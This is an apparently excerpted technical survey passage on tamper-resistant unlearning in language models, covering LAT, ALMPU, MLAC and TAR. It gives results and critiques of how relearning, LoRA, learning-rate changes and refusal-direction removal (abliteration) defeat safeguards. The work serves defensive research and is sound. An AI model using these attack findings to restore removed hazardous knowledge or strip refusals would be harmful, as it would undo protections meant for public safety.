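The targeted version suits unlearning because the forget set specifies the unwanted output exactly, while the wanted output is vague. For example, there is no correct way for the model to continue a virology paper it should no longer know. An untargeted attacker can also succeed by disrupting the activations until the model produces gibberish. Training against that addresses the wrong problem, since gibberish doesn't reveal the forgotten knowledge. If $\tilde y_i$ is the forgotten text itself, the targeted attacker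 looks for the change that restores the knowledge. Minimising the loss on that text is the same as maximising its log-probability, so this attacker maximises $K$ from the general adversarial objective, with $\mathcal{A}$ limited to small changes in activations. In the jailbreak experiments, where both versions are easy to define, untargeted LAT did about as well as targeted LAT against some attacks and much worse against others.

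### What it did for unlearned models

Sheshadri and colleagues added targeted LAT to two unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B, with the WMDP biology and cybersecurity texts as the forget sets. One was a form of gradient ascent whose loss levels off as the forgotten text becomes unlikely. The other was RMU. After trying several combinations of layers, they got the best results with RMU by perturbing the activations just before the layer where RMU acts. For each forget-set text, the inner loop finds

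$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,x\big)$$

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts each token of $x$ from those before it. The outer loop then applies RMU's usual loss with $\delta^*$ present, pushing the perturbed activations towards the random vector. Attacker and defender are therefore working on different quantities. The attacker tries to improve the model's predictions, while the defender moves a vector one layer further on and relies on the predictions staying bad as a result.

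Sheshadri and colleagues tested the unlearned models by training them on a single batch of two examples from the forget set for up to 20 steps. They measured WMDP accuracy after 5, 10 and 20 steps and kept the highest score. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the standard error over three training runs.

| Method | WMDP-Bio after relearning | WMDP-Cyber after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model (no unlearning or relearning) | 62.5 | 43.2 |
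| Gradient ascent | 63.0 ± 1.5 | 42.2 ± 0.9 |
| Gradient ascent with LAT | 55.4 ± 3.8 | 40.0 ± 1.1 |
| RMU | 50.3 ± 5.8 | 35.0 ± 1.2 |
| RMU with LAT | 43.0 ± 7.4 | 31.0 ± 2.0 |

LAT helped in all four comparisons, though the standard errors are large. In biology, RMU with LAT ended 7.3 points below RMU alone, but the standard error of that difference is about 9.4 points, so it could easily be chance. The other three differences are between 1.5 and 1.9 times their standard errors. Averaged over both unlearning methods, relearning closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model when LAT was not used and 59.9% when it was.

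That average doesn't show where the improvement came from. RMU alone lowered the cybersecurity score to 28.4%, and relearning raised it by 6.6 points. With LAT, the score started at 24.4%, and relearning raised it by the same amount. For gradient ascent in biology, relearning added 25.6 points without LAT and 28.5 points with it. The recovery fraction still fell, from 0.45 to 0.35 for RMU and from 1.02 to 0.80 for gradient ascent, because LAT had lowered the scores further before relearning began. A defender would still prefer the lower final scores, but they aren't clear evidence that the knowledge had become harder to recover.

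LAT did little harm to general ability. Adding it to RMU lowered the model's score by 1.2 points on MMLU and by 2.1 points, from 35.8% to 33.7%, on AGIEval, a benchmark of exam questions. Adding it to gradient ascent slightly raised both scores.

In another experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues made Llama-2 forget the Harry Potter books and tested it using only prompts. With LAT, the model's familiarity with the books fell from 0.038 to 0.012 when the questions were in Spanish, and from 0.116 to 0.039 when the prompt contained summaries of the books. MMLU accuracy fell from 45.6% to 43.9%. LAT seems to help against prompts unlike those in training, but they warn that its results depended heavily on the choice of dataset, layer and perturbation size. All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

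### The same attacker with other unlearning losses

Yuan, Jin and colleagues, in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, a paper from the 2025 AAAI conference, applied nearly the same idea to gradient ascent and NPO. They call it latent adversarial unlearning. With $\mathcal{L}$ as the prediction loss on the forgotten answer $y_f$, their objective is

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x_f,y_f)\sim D_F}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\kappa}\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_f)+\delta),\,y_f\big)\Big]$$

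together with a loss on the retain set in most versions. Here attacker and defender do fight over one quantity. Yuan and colleagues had prompts in mind: they had found that an automatically optimised suffix could make an unlearned model answer again. Any prompt affects a model's answer through its activations, so they reasoned that training against altered activations would cover adversarial prompts without a slow search through possible wordings. They perturbed layer 4 and took six inner steps.

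On RWKU, a benchmark for forgetting real-world knowledge, Llama-3-8B originally scored 76.9 on the subjects it was meant to forget. Plain NPO lowered this to 40.3 and the adversarial version to 15.5. On neighbouring subjects, which the model should have remembered, the score fell from 87.6 to 75.1 with plain NPO and to 63.3 with the adversarial version. The adversarial version lowered the first score much further, but part of that is heavier unlearning. A fairer test would run plain NPO until it did the same damage to neighbouring subjects, then compare the scores on the subjects to be forgotten.

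Yuan and colleagues say that their methods have almost no effect on general capabilities. Most of their results support this, but adversarial gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B without a retain loss is an exception. It lowered the score on neighbouring subjects from 72.0 to 24.3 and the score on a test of general factual knowledge from 61.2 to 28.8. Plain gradient ascent lowered these scores to 41.4 and 48.7.

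In side experiments, moving the perturbation to later layers shrank its benefit until the results matched ordinary NPO, and perturbing the embeddings had no effect. Even with no inner steps, which left $\delta$ a small random vector, the model forgot more than it did under plain NPO. Too many steps made forgetting worse than a moderate number did. Some of the benefit may therefore come from noise rather than an attacker's search. This comparison measures only how much the model forgot, not how well it withstood an attack.

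When attacked with optimised suffixes, models trained without the adversary regained nearly twice as much unlearned knowledge as models trained with it. Yuan and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning restored the knowledge in any of these models, so their results provide little evidence about weight tampering.

### Perturbing selected attention heads

At the same conference a year later, Tian and Zhou's *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation* presented a method that does aim to resist fine-tuning, called Adaptive Localized Memory Perturbation Unlearning (ALMPU). It perturbs only some of the model's attention heads, the units within each layer that carry information between tokens.

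ALMPU begins by finding the attention heads that matter most for the forget set. It multiplies each head's output by adjustable factors and trains only those factors to make the model better at predicting forget-set text, with a penalty that keeps most of them near zero. The heads whose factors grow most each get a perturbation vector. Training then alternates between two stages. The first updates the model's weights with RMU's loss. The second holds the weights fixed and adjusts the perturbation vectors so that the model's predictions on forget-set text match those of the original model again.

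Adversarial training requires updating the weights while the perturbations are applied, but the published algorithm doesn't do this. Tian and Zhou describe the first stage as running "without involving adversarial perturbations", and the pseudocode adds the perturbations only in the second stage. Nothing from the second stage feeds back into the first, so following the algorithm exactly would produce the same weights as RMU alone.

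Yet the reported results differ sharply from RMU's. Perhaps the code leaves the perturbations on during the first stage, as Tian and Zhou's explanation of the method requires. They could also have left the perturbations in the finished model, but that should have made it worse at forgetting, because the perturbations are meant to restore the forgotten predictions. It isn't clear from the paper which they did.

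The table shows recovery fractions for Zephyr-7B after fine-tuning on examples from the biology forget set, calculated from the scores that Tian and Zhou report.

| Forget-set examples | RMU | ALMPU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | −0.02 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

ALMPU resists recovery much better with ten examples, but most of the advantage is gone with fifty. Tian and Zhou saw the same pattern on a smaller scale when they added perturbations at every layer to gradient ascent. The perturbations lowered the recovery fraction from 0.90 to 0.65 with ten examples, but only from 0.97 to 0.94 with fifty.

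The paper gives no error bars for these figures. It also gives no general-ability scores for the unlearned models, so readers can't check whether ALMPU's resistance comes from damage to the model. The attacks may also have been weak. RMU kept almost all of its effect after fine-tuning on 500 samples of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and did as well as ALMPU. Yet other researchers had restored most of what RMU suppressed with ten retain-set examples or 100 steps on general web text.

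Selecting heads seems to matter less than the paper suggests. When Tian and Zhou perturbed every head in the RMU layer, the model was slightly more resistant after 50 examples than when they perturbed only the selected heads. The advantage of selecting heads was lower accuracy on WMDP-Bio before any attack, at 29.9% compared with 36.1% for perturbing every head.

### Steering, direction removal and noise

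Attackers who steer a model usually add or remove one direction, whereas LAT looks for a new vector for every text. Researchers now use both techniques to test unlearned models. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) uses the question-by-question steering of Seyitoğlu and colleagues as a recovery attack, and *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) removes the directions that separate an unlearned model from the original, as Łucki and colleagues did. Training against such attacks is more common in work on refusal, where an attacker removes the direction that makes a model decline harmful requests, a technique known as abliteration.

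*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) simulates abliteration in the inner loop of training. At each step, the method computes a refusal direction for every layer, picks the layer where removing that direction most increases the likelihood of harmful answers, and edits the weights to remove it. It then computes an update that makes harmful text less likely in the edited model and applies it to the unedited model. After this training, abliteration still succeeded on 49% of attempts, down from 93% for an ordinary model, even though the training had simulated this same attack. For two models that already had defences against fine-tuning, the success rate fell from 80% to 64% and from 76% to 55%.

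*INSEP* (2026) trains the model so that harmful and harmless prompts are hard to tell apart along the refusal direction. Attackers find this direction by comparing average activations on the two kinds of prompt, so the training leaves them with a poor estimate. This would be difficult to apply to unlearning on an open-weight model, because anyone who still has the original weights can find the direction by comparing the original and unlearned models on the same text, without any harmless prompts. Refusal training also leaves the model's knowledge intact by design, so resistance to abliteration shows only that a behaviour is hard to switch off.

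Random noise is the simplest activation change to train against. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of forget-set examples during unlearning so that the model also forgets similar examples. In early trials, noise alone left the unlearning incomplete, so the method also augments the data. Noise is a weak attack because a random vector in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically has only about $1/\sqrt{4096}=1/64$ of its length along any given direction. If one direction restores the knowledge, a noise vector of length $\varepsilon$ moves the activations only about $\varepsilon/64$ in that direction, while a targeted attack of the same length can move them the full $\varepsilon$.

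Unlearned models may not need much help against noise. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) found that, at layer 8, noise disturbed the processing of forget-set text markedly less in models unlearned by RMU-like methods or preference optimisation than in the original model. Models unlearned in these ways are still easy to restore by fine-tuning, so low sensitivity to noise is not enough to protect them against it.

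### Would this protect the weights as well?

The argument that it would begins with a simple fact: changing a model's weights affects its output only by changing what it computes on the way. Suppose an attacker replaces the weights $\theta$ in the lower part of the model with $\theta'$. For any text $x$, the activations at the cut change by

$$\delta(x)=f_{\theta'}(x)-f_\theta(x)$$

so the upper part receives exactly what it would have received from an attacker who added $\delta(x)$ to the activations. The match between removing a direction and editing the weights, which *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) also relies on, is a special case. So is ALMPU's perturbation, which is one fixed vector per head for all texts and so amounts to an edited bias.

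Now let $\mathcal{W}_\varepsilon$ be the set of all replacement weights for which $\delta(x)$ is no longer than $\varepsilon$ on any forget-set text, and let $K_x$ be the log-probability that the model gives to the text $x$. Then

$$\max_{\theta'\in\mathcal{W}_\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_x\big[K_x\big(g_\theta(f_{\theta'}(x))\big)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}K_x\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

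because the attacker on the left must use the same weights for every text, while the one on the right can choose a new $\delta$ each time. A model that withstands every activation change up to $\varepsilon$ therefore withstands every weight change in $\mathcal{W}_\varepsilon$. For a single matrix $W$ with input $v$, a change $\Delta W$ shifts the output by $\Delta W\,v$. If the inputs have length 10 and $\varepsilon=1$, then the model is safe against any $\Delta W$ that stretches vectors by a factor of at most 0.1.

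This guarantee is real but limited in three ways. First, it doesn't apply to the weights above the cut, which an attacker can change just as freely. Sheshadri and colleagues cut the model just before the RMU layer, which is layer 7 of 32 in Zephyr-7B, according to Tian and Zhou. Most of the network therefore lies outside the guarantee, including the RMU layer itself, where an attacker could undo part of RMU's edit. Second, nothing keeps fine-tuning within $\varepsilon$, and an attack that reverses RMU has to move very large activations a long way back. Third, the inequality holds only if the defender has found the worst $\delta$, which a few steps of gradient descent on a sample of texts may miss.

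*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested circuit breaking on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, with and without LAT. Circuit breaking trains activations on forget-set text to point at right angles to their original directions. The version with LAT withstood activation attacks well on multiple-choice questions, even though the attacks and the training had only one layer in common. But fine-tuning on WikiText quickly undid both versions. *Deep Ignorance* describes the combined method as similar in its algorithm to TAR, which simulates fine-tuning. It identifies the main difference as how the attacker is represented, and this difference seems to have mattered a lot in this test.

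Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) report an even less favourable comparison in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*. They made a model forget the Harry Potter books and then fine-tuned it for 50 steps on 100 samples from the forget set. Verbatim reproduction of the books rose from 0.4 to 91.9 out of 100 with RMU, and from 1.0 to 93.9 with RMU and LAT. Almost everything came back in both models, although they did not start out equal, because the RMU model had lost most of its general usefulness and the LAT version had kept much more. In a later benchmark where lower scores are better, RMU with LAT scored 0.64 under its worst tampering attack, compared with 0.57 for RMU alone.

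Yan and colleagues' own method, PRISM, gives the hypothesis some support. One part trains a small classifier to recognise forget-set text from a model's activations, perturbing those activations to make the classifier robust. It then trains the language model until the classifier labels forget-set text as harmless. A separate part trains against small weight changes. Removing the activation part raised verbatim reproduction after 100 steps of relearning from 6.8 to 11.1, and the score for knowledge of the books from 33.0 to 41.0. Training on activations therefore helped against fine-tuning, but this is only indirect evidence for LAT because the simulated attacker tried to fool a classifier and never tried to make the language model recall anything.

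The size of the attack may explain much of the disagreement. Sheshadri and colleagues saw a benefit against 20 steps on two examples, and Yan and colleagues saw none against 50 steps on 100. ALMPU's advantage also shrank as the number of examples grew, although it is unclear what its training simulated. This is roughly what we would expect from the inequality if short attacks change activations by no more than $\varepsilon$ and longer ones change them by more. A direct test would be to fine-tune a LAT-trained model, measure $\|\delta(x)\|$ as the attack proceeds, and see whether the knowledge returns at about the point where that length passes $\varepsilon$. If it returns sooner, the changes above the cut are probably the cause, and a larger $\varepsilon$ wouldn't help.

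## Training against simulated fine-tuning

Latent adversarial training gave little protection once an attacker fine-tuned on more than a handful of examples. A more direct defence puts the fine-tuning attack in the inner loop of training. The defender copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on hazardous text, measures how much knowledge has returned, and adjusts the original so that the next attack recovers less. This creates a mathematical problem because the defender must adjust the original weights based on how the model behaves after the attack.

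### Self-destructing models

In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) wanted to publish a model that people could use for harmless tasks but could not easily adapt to a chosen harmful one. Researchers usually use meta-learning to look for starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly, but Henderson and colleagues adapted it to look for weights from which the model learns the harmful task slowly.

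They compare the released model with a model whose weights are random. Let $M$ be performance on the harmful task, $D_n$ a set of $n$ training examples, and $\mathcal{F}$ the fine-tuning procedures that the attacker can afford to try. The released weights $\theta$ give the attacker an advantage over random weights $\theta_r$ of

$$\mathcal{E}_n(\theta)=\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}M\big(f(\theta,D_n)\big)-\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}M\big(f(\theta_r,D_n)\big)$$

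If this is zero or less, the attacker might as well start from scratch.

Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), runs a short fine-tuning attack in every round. It records the harmful-task loss $\ell_k$ after each of the attack's $K$ steps, and then updates the original weights:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\ell_{\text{desired}}-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell_k\Big)$$

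where $\eta$ is the step size. The update lowers the loss on the desired task and, because of the minus sign, raises the attacker's loss along its whole path. The attacker improves too. It has its own output layer and its own learning rate (the size of its steps), and the outer loop trains both to make the attack work better.

The harmful task in Henderson and colleagues' experiment had two possible answers. A model with the highest possible loss on such a task gets every answer wrong, so an attacker only has to flip the answers to get them all right. They therefore gave the simulated attacker a small extra layer that could do the flipping. Adding this layer, which they refitted at every step, helped modestly.

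The experiment used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and a collection of professional biographies. The model was supposed to recognise a person's profession but not their gender. Henderson and colleagues replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their", since otherwise even a model with random weights could exceed 90% accuracy on gender after ten examples. After 50,000 rounds of MLAC, a test attacker tried 50 combinations of fine-tuning settings. It recognised gender about as well starting from the MLAC weights as from random ones, whatever the amount of data, and the model could still recognise professions.

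Simulating the attack was essential. An older method, equivalent to MLAC without the inner steps or the answer-flipping layer, had no visible effect once the attacker fine-tuned. Sixteen inner steps were enough to bring the attacker close to the random baseline, even though the test attacker could take up to 1,000 steps. This result is encouraging, but the experiment covered only one two-way classification task on a tiny model, and the attacker's examples came from the same collection as the defender's. Henderson and colleagues left larger models, related datasets and attackers who train small add-on modules to later work.

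### How TAR works

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) scaled the idea up to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model. The paper's method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts with ordinary unlearning and then trains the unlearned model against simulated attacks.

The initial unlearning, which they call Random Mapping, resembles RMU but gives each token in the vocabulary its own random vector and works at every layer. If $h_\theta(t)$ is the activation vector for a token $t$ and $r(t)$ is that token's random vector, it minimises

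$$1-\left|\frac{h_\theta(t)\cdot r(t)}{\|h_\theta(t)\|\,\|r(t)\|}\right|$$

averaged over the forget set, together with the usual prediction loss on the retain set. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so the loss is zero when they lie along the same line. This step doesn't need to withstand tampering, and by itself it doesn't.

Next comes the adversarial training. In each outer step, the program picks an attack at random from a short list and fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps. The attacker trains on 80% of the forget data. At points along the way, the defender uses a batch from the other 20% to measure how resistant the copy still is. The program then discards the copy and updates the original weights to reduce

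$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}\big(a(\theta)\big)\Big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$ is the list of attacks, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is the tamper-resistance loss, and the two $\lambda$s set the balance between resistance and usefulness. This objective differs from the general one for adversarial training only in that TAR averages over the listed attacks instead of looking for the most damaging one. Each simulated attacker optimises its own weights, but training doesn't search for the learning rate or dataset that would make the attack most effective.

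The retain loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_R}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta,x)+\big\|h_\theta(x)-h_{G}(x)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the prediction loss, and $h_G$ is the activations of the model as it was just after Random Mapping. The second part works like RMU's retain term. In an early version of TAR, leaving it out lowered accuracy on general knowledge from 54.9% to 49.6%.

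### A gradient through the attack

To update the original weights, the defender has to know how a change to them would affect the loss after the attack. Suppose the attacker takes a single step of size $\alpha$ on a loss $\ell$, so that the attacked weights are $\theta'=\theta-\alpha\nabla\ell(\theta)$. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta')=(I-\alpha H)\,\nabla_{\theta'}\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta')$$

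where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\ell$, which describes how the attacker's step would change if it began from slightly different weights. An attack of 64 steps produces a product of 64 such factors. Keeping track of them is feasible for BERT-tiny but very expensive for a model with 8 billion weights.

TAR replaces the whole product with $I$. This treats the difference between the attacked weights and the original weights $\theta$ as a constant, so the defender computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it unaltered to $\theta$. This shortcut is called a straight-through estimator, or a first-order approximation.

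The straight-through gradient ignores how much the attack shrinks each of the defender's changes, as a toy case shows. Let the attacker's loss along one weight $w$ be $\tfrac12 c\,w^2$, so that each attack step multiplies $w$ by $1-\alpha c$. If $\alpha c=0.01$, a change that the defender makes to $w$ shrinks to 53% of its size over 64 steps. If $\alpha c=0.1$, it shrinks to about 0.1%. The exact gradient would be close to zero for the second kind of change, because the attack undoes it, but the straight-through gradient treats both kinds as if they lasted in full. Rerunning the attack at every outer step helps to correct this, because the defender can see which of its earlier changes failed to last.

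### Why TAR maximises entropy

The obvious tamper-resistance objective, used by MLAC, is to maximise the loss that the attacker is trying to minimise. For a language model, that loss is the cross-entropy, $-\log p(\text{true next token})$. Tamirisa and colleagues tried this and found that the attacker's loss rose sharply for the first few steps, then fell and stayed low for the rest of the run.

They got much better results by maximising the entropy of the attacked model's predictions,

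$$H(p)=-\sum_{v=1}^{V}p_v\log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$ and $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely, and it then equals $\log V$. Llama-3 has 128,256 tokens, so the maximum is 11.76. With this loss, the simulated attacker eventually made no headway at any point in its 64 steps.

Part of the explanation is that cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a huge value early in the attack can make up for low values later. Suppose the defender measures the loss at 16 points. A model with a loss of 200 at the first point and 2 at the other fifteen averages 14.4, while one that guesses uniformly throughout averages only 11.76. The defender would therefore prefer the first model, even though an attacker could recover its knowledge almost immediately. Entropy can't go above 11.76 at any point, so its average is highest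 only when it reaches that maximum at every point.

That can't be the full explanation, because Tamirisa and colleagues had capped the cross-entropy in the comparison and the attacker still recovered. The direction of the updates may also matter. With a straight-through gradient, a defender who maximises cross-entropy uses the same kind of update as the attacker, with the sign reversed. This moves the starting point backwards along the attacker's path, and a few attack steps may be enough to undo it.

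A model can reach high cross-entropy by confidently predicting the wrong token, since the loss depends only on the probability of the true token. An attacker could reverse such a pattern, as with the flipped answers that worried Henderson and colleagues. Maximum entropy leaves no pattern in the predictions to reverse.

The effect lasted well beyond the 64 simulated steps. In one 1,000-step attack on the finished model, entropy stayed close to its maximum for about 200 steps, and the attacker's loss never fell below 7. The same attack on LLMU, an unlearning method based on gradient ascent, took fewer than 20 steps to bring the loss into the range where knowledge returns. Tamirisa and colleagues also adapted MLAC to Llama-3-8B, with capped cross-entropy as its loss. The MLAC model averaged 50.6% accuracy on WMDP-Bio after attacks, compared with 35.2% for TAR, and had lost more of its general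 knowledge.

### Results on Llama-3-8B

The main results are below, in per cent. General accuracy is the MMLU score excluding the subjects closest to the forgotten one. The scores after attack are averages over 26 fine-tuning attacks in biology and 24 each in chemistry and cybersecurity. The recovery fractions are calculated from the other columns.

| Domain | Model | General accuracy | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack | Recovery fraction |
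|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Undefended | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 | – |
| Biology | RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 | 0.86 |
| Biology | TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 0.17 |
| Chemistry | Undefended | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 | – |
| Chemistry | RMU | 67.6 | 27.5 | 46.0 | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 | −0.07 |
| Cybersecurity | Undefended | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 | – |
| Cybersecurity | RMU | 66.8 | 29.5 | 42.2 | 0.75 |
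| Cybersecurity | TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 0.22 |

These differences are far larger than any LAT achieved against fine-tuning, but TAR also greatly reduced general accuracy. In the biology experiment, accuracy on subjects that were not meant to be unlearned fell by 12.6 points. Since guessing scores 25%, that is a loss of about 30% of the undefended model's accuracy above chance.

The defender can preserve more general accuracy by accepting less resistance. With $\lambda_{\text{TR}}=1$ instead of 4, general accuracy in the biology experiment was 62.5% and WMDP-Bio accuracy after attack was 39.9%. Raising $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ from 1 to 4 therefore reduced general accuracy by 7.8 points and WMDP-Bio accuracy after attack by 4.7 points, which looks like a poor tradeoff.

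Some of the resistance seems to come from the model losing general ability when attacked. Tamirisa and colleagues report that whenever the score on hazardous knowledge stayed low after an attack, general accuracy was also low. They consider this acceptable because the attacker is the one left with a ruined model. But an honest user could also ruin the model this way, by fine-tuning on data that happens to contain some forget-set material.

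In a test of whether harmless fine-tuning still works, training the TAR biology model on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP-Bio score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. However, the test used a learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$, a tenth of the lowest rate in the simulated attacks. The same result would be more reassuring at the rates that TAR had trained the model to resist.

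TAR can also use other losses. To protect refusals, Tamirisa and colleagues replaced entropy with a loss that rewards the attacked model for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer. The gains were much smaller. After five fine-tuning attacks, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary chat model. Before any fine-tuning, the TAR model was easier to jailbreak, at 31.4% compared with 14.7%.

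### Twenty-six attackers of one kind

Twenty-six attacks sounds like a diverse test. This is what varied among them in the biology experiment, next to what varied in training.

| Setting | Simulated in training | Used in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of set-ups | 6 | 26 |
| Steps | 64 | 500 |
| Text | Two forget sets; retain text followed by forget text | One of the same forget sets; an unseen forget set; retain text; forget text followed by retain text |
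| Optimiser | AdamW | AdamW, Schedule-Free AdamW, Adadelta, SGD with Nesterov momentum |
| Learning rate | $2\times10^{-5}$, $4\times10^{-5}$ | $2\times10^{-6}$, $2\times10^{-5}$, $4\times10^{-5}$ |
| Schedule | No warm-up | No warm-up, 30-step warm-up, periodic restarts |
| Batch size | 64 | 32, 64, 128 |
| Weights trained | All | All, or LoRA of rank 16 |

(An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. A warm-up raises the learning rate gradually at the start, and periodic restarts lower it and then set it back up again.)

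Every attack on both lists fine-tunes the model on text. None steers its activations, removes a direction, or prunes, merges or quantises it. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of tampering also need testing.

Even among fine-tuning attacks, the average of 35.2% hides a split. Eighteen of the 26 ended between 24% and 30%, so they recovered next to nothing. These include the attacks on unseen text, the ones with different batch sizes, and all of the full fine-tuning runs with ordinary AdamW at the two learning rates from training, unless they used restarts. The other eight did far better:

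| Test attack | WMDP-Bio after attack, two runs with different learning rates or warm-ups |
|---|---|
| LoRA | 68, 62 |
| Learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$ | 60, 61 |
| Periodic restarts | 53, 52 |
| Adadelta | 43, 44 |

An attacker can choose the best of these attacks, so the average result understates the risk. The best one reached 68%, a recovery fraction of 0.94, and was among those that needed the least compute, since LoRA trains only a small number of weights. A lower learning rate worked for the attacker even though it means smaller changes, perhaps because it avoids the breakdown that faster training causes.

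The defence held up better in the other two domains. The best attack reached 38% in chemistry and 36% in cybersecurity, and attacks with the slow learning rate failed in both. But the undefended model had less knowledge of these subjects, so there was less to recover.

One experiment shows the effect of making the training attacks more diverse. An attack that mixed retain-set and forget-set training had broken earlier versions of TAR, so Tamirisa and colleagues added a similar attack to the training list. This lowered average WMDP-Bio accuracy after the two mixed test attacks from 58.7% to 29.7%, and after all 26 test attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%. For the 24 attacks that weren't mixed, the average still fell from about 43.8% to 35.7%, so training against one more kind of fine-tuning also gave some protection against fine-tuning attacks that were not on the list.

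The simulated attack in training used retain-set text and then forget-set text, while the test attack used them in the reverse order. Adding the mixed attack to training did not close the gap for LoRA. The researchers added it after seeing what broke the defence, so they already knew about the mixed attack when they ran the final test.

### From thousands of steps to hundreds

Tamirisa and colleagues posted four versions of the paper between August 2024 and February 2025, and narrowed its main claim. In September 2024, they wrote that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". They had tested 28 attackers in biology, most of them for 1,000 steps and two for 5,000. In the final version, they changed the claim to "hundreds of steps", dropped the two longest attacks and stopped all the others at 500 steps.

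*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and others, 2024) examined TAR independently and found that the outcome of a 1,000-step attack depended on the order of the attacker's examples. Tamirisa and colleagues then discovered a fault in their tests. The software that shuffled the examples had ignored their random seeds and used a default, so the test attackers had gone through the data only in orders that the simulated attackers had already used. After fixing this, they ran the same attack with five different orders. The attacker's loss stayed high for the first 500 steps in every run, but the runs varied after that.

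Reshuffling the examples in the same attack made a difference to the result beyond 500 steps, though nobody would list it as a separate kind of tampering. A defender can therefore overfit to a feature of the simulated attack, such as the order of the examples, that they never thought of as a choice.

A second fault was that one of the supposedly harmless datasets used to preserve general ability contained a good deal of forget-set material, so certain prompts could still elicit the knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues cleaned the data and trained new models, which did not have this weakness.

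The new results also suggest that resistance comes almost entirely from the adversarial training rather than the initial unlearning step, Random Mapping. In the 2024 version, skipping Random Mapping raised the average score after attack from 31.3% to 46.9%, so the step looked essential for resistance. In the final version, skipping it raised the score only from 35.2% to 35.5%. Random Mapping still matters before an attack, when the model without it scores 47.3% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 28.1% for the full TAR model.

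### What the simulation costs

For hazardous knowledge, the final settings are 750 outer steps with one 64-step attack in each, and the 2024 version used the same numbers. That makes

$$750\times64=48{,}000$$

attacker steps to train one model against one domain. The defender also has to compute the tamper-resistance gradient at points along each attack. Doing so at every fourth step, the spacing that Tamirisa and colleagues give as an example, adds another 12,000 gradient calculations. RMU needed 250 updates in the same experiments. The batches aren't the same size, so the comparison is rough, but TAR takes a couple of hundred times as many calculations.

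Ideally, the defender would train against separate attacks of every length from 1 to 64 steps, but that would take 2,080 attacker steps per outer step, or 1.56 million in total. TAR instead runs one attack and treats the intermediate models as if they were the results of shorter ones. This takes far fewer steps, but all the simulated attacks from one run share the same learning rate and much of the same data, so they add little variety.

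Longer simulated attacks help. Tamirisa and colleagues compared inner loops of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, and each increase kept the test attacker's loss high for longer. They see this as a way to use more compute to gain robustness, but the compute required grows quickly. Simulating the full 500 steps of their test attacks would take 375,000 attacker steps, and simulating a 5,000-step attack would take 3.75 million, while the real attacker runs each attack only once.

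Memory is another constraint. Training ran on eight A100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, and the program had to move the defender's optimiser out of GPU memory before every simulated attack to make room. Tamirisa and colleagues list the resources needed to scale to larger models as one of the method's main limitations.

Adding variety to the simulated attacks draws on the same budget as making them longer. If the program draws evenly from the six biology set-ups, each gets about 125 runs. With 24 set-ups, each would get about 31, unless the defender ran more outer steps. We don't know whether 31 runs would be enough. The experiment with the mixed attack suggests that adding a well-chosen attack can also protect against some similar ones, in which case the defender might need fewer runs of each.

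### Learning or strengthening the attacker

A defender could also let the simulated attacker tune its own settings. MLAC partly did this by training the attacker's learning rate, whereas TAR fixed two rates in advance and then failed in biology against a third. A simulated attacker that tuned its own rate might have found that weakness during training. A simpler remedy is to train against more rates, as the September 2024 chemistry experiments did by adding $2\times10^{-6}$. Tamirisa and colleagues expect such targeted patches to fix the remaining weaknesses easily, including the weakness to LoRA, but they hadn't tried one for LoRA.

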